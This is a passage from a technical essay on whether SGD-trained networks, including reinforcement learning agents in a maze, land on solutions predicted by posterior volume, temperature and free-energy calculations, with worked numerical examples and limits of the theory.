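Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that SGD's local steady state is still close to the posterior. In their theory, it is the posterior at a changed temperature, corrected for how easily SGD can reach each region. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the weights travel more slowly than in an ordinary random walk. If distance grew as the fourth root of time, for example, 10,000 times as many steps would take the weights 10 times as far, not 100 times. The theory assumes large batches and replaces the noise in all directions with a single number, which is the simplification that fails in the table. It also describes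 behaviour after a very long time, whereas large training runs end on a schedule and usually lower the step size towards the end, so that the weights nearly stop moving.

### Models that never fit all the data

Gardner's volume includes only weights that fit every training example. No language model fits its pretraining text perfectly, because the next word is often unpredictable and there is too much text to memorize. The usual replacement multiplies the prior over weights by exp(−nL/T), where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss, and T is a temperature. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, T = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, but training need not correspond to T = 1.

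The choice of T can determine which solution has the higher posterior probability. In the earlier free-energy example, the posterior switched from the simpler region A to the lower-loss region B at about 117,000 examples. Setting T = 10 is equivalent to dividing the number of examples by 10, so the switch moves to 1.17 million. With 500,000 examples, B is about 10^160 times more probable than A at T = 1, but A is about 10^25 times more probable than B at T = 10.

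Zhang, Saxe and colleagues express the same competition in terms of loss per example and entropy per weight, with 1/α as the temperature, where α is the number of examples per weight. At ten examples per weight, an extra 0.01 nats of entropy per weight offsets an extra 0.001 of loss per example.

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the temperature of SGD. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at many fixed step sizes, with 1.6 million steps per run, and kept the weights on a sphere. They estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 snapshots of the weights, and defined the temperature T as the rate at which loss rises with entropy from one step size to the next.

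A network with 8 channels was too small to fit all the images, and its temperature stayed positive and rose smoothly with the step size. A network with 64 channels could fit them all, and at small step sizes its temperature fell towards zero during training. When a network fits every example, the gradient of every batch vanishes, so no noise stops the loss from falling. Sadrtdinov and colleagues grouped many large pretrained models with the small network, and fine-tuning on small data sets with the large one.

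The experiment is encouraging, but the test is fairly weak. T is defined so that SGD minimizes the free energy, so the data could only have contradicted the claim that such a T exists and rises with the step size. The entropy estimate is also rough. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites work that assigned each layer its own temperature and found a more complicated dependence on the training settings than step size divided by batch size. If the layers do have different temperatures, no single T describes the network.

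Even the simple rule for temperature needs adjusting for practical training. According to Huang and Deng, momentum (carrying over part of each update into the next) multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m), a factor of 10 at the common setting m = 0.9. They also say the rule breaks down for large batches. The temperature changes during a run because the step size does.

### Training in stages

A large language model typically goes through pretraining on text, fine-tuning on selected examples, and reinforcement learning. A single posterior does not account for the order of these stages, although order clearly mattered for Brown and Young's maze agents.

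A natural repair is to centre a new prior on the pretrained weights, but the result then depends on the prior's width. Suppose the two-cue classifier starts out relying on cue B and training requires a total weight of at least 6. Under a Gaussian prior, the share of solutions that follow cue A is close to zero at a width of 0.1 per weight, 15% at a width of 1 and 74% at a width of 10. The narrowest prior agrees with gradient descent, but one could not have known in advance which width to use. The width summarizes the effects of the step size, the number of steps and everything else that limits how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

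The starting point probably matters most when the network can fit all the fine-tuning data. The noise then dies out, and the network stays near the first solution it finds. How strongly this affects large models is mostly unknown. AISI cites some evidence that early training irreversibly shapes how a network later generalizes, but notes a lack of systematic studies. It also asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during further fine-tuning, and knows of no prior work on that question.

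### Reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, the data set exists before training starts, and each example removes part of the volume. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the rewards for its own actions, so a model with different weights would have collected different data. There is therefore no fixed set of constraints to define the volume one would calculate.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, get around this by treating recorded episodes as the data. For each episode τ_i, they also keep the weights w_i that produced it. They then estimate how well any other weights w would do:

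G_n(w) = average over i of [q_w(τ_i) / q_(w_i)(τ_i)] × g(τ_i).

Here q_w(τ) is the probability that a model with weights w produces episode τ, and g(τ) is the episode's regret, the amount by which its reward falls short of what an optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) would earn on average. The ratio gives more influence to episodes that w would have produced more often. It depends only on the model's action probabilities, because the environment's response probabilities cancel. The posterior is the prior multiplied by exp(−nG_n(w)).

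Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy of a region around an optimal policy has the same form as in supervised learning, nG + λ ln n, with regret in place of loss. The same formula holds around other local minima under an additional condition on the variance. The proof assumes that no episode can beat the optimal policy's average reward from the same starting position. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but fails in any game where a lucky episode can beat that average.

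The ratios also become extreme in long episodes. If the recorded model chose an action with probability 0.5 at every step and the new weights would choose it with probability 0.9, the ratio is 357 after 10 steps and about 2 × 10^16 after 64. A handful of episodes would dominate the average. A language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, so the estimate would be useless unless the two models were very similar.

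The experiments used a maze without inner walls, 11 cells on each side, in which a mouse earns more reward the sooner it reaches a piece of cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Most agents went through three plateaus:

| Behaviour | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| Heads for the corner and takes the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
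| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 training runs. Regret fell each time λ rose, which fits the prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. An agent whose training stops on the middle plateau has learned to go to the corner, much as the CoinRun agents learned to go right. λ differs by about 200 between the last two plateaus, so if going to the corner had only 0.01 more regret than going to the cheese, the formula would favour the corner until about 250,000 episodes.

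This agreement is qualitative. Elliott and colleagues leave open how their posterior relates to the weights SGD reaches. The recorded episodes also come from the training run, so the posterior describes the run after the fact. Predicting the outcome before training would require knowing which episodes the model will produce.

### Wrong numbers and wrong rankings

When we use volumes to predict which of two objectives training will produce, an error matters only if it affects their volumes differently. An error that multiplies both volumes by the same factor cancels out of their ratio.

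Gaussian substitutes preserve differences in covariance, such as one cue being stronger than another, but they can erase other differences. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the Gaussian substitute gives the same predicted test error for a target that depends on a single direction and a target with random coefficients, although the actual test errors differ. A volume calculation using the same substitute could not rank such targets.

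When comparing the total volumes of functions, limits on the size of the weights may change the volumes but not their ranking. Comparisons of local volumes are less reliable, because one network may be further out along its curve of equivalent weight settings. A prior that allows a wider range for the weights that one rule uses can reverse the ranking, as it did with the two cues.

Using the wrong temperature doesn't change the ranking of two solutions if one has both the lower loss and the larger volume. If one has the lower loss and the other has the larger volume, the ranking can depend on the temperature. SGD's extra preference for flat regions can also change the ranking when the two are nearly tied. A large enough difference in entropy outweighs both effects.

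Training in stages and reinforcement learning can change the ranking of solutions by volume, even when the difference in volume is large. A calculation that uses the wrong starting point or data measures the volumes for a different training run, so even a large difference there can't be used to predict the result of this one. In reinforcement learning, two runs of the same program can explore differently and collect different episodes, so the objective with the larger volume may differ between them.
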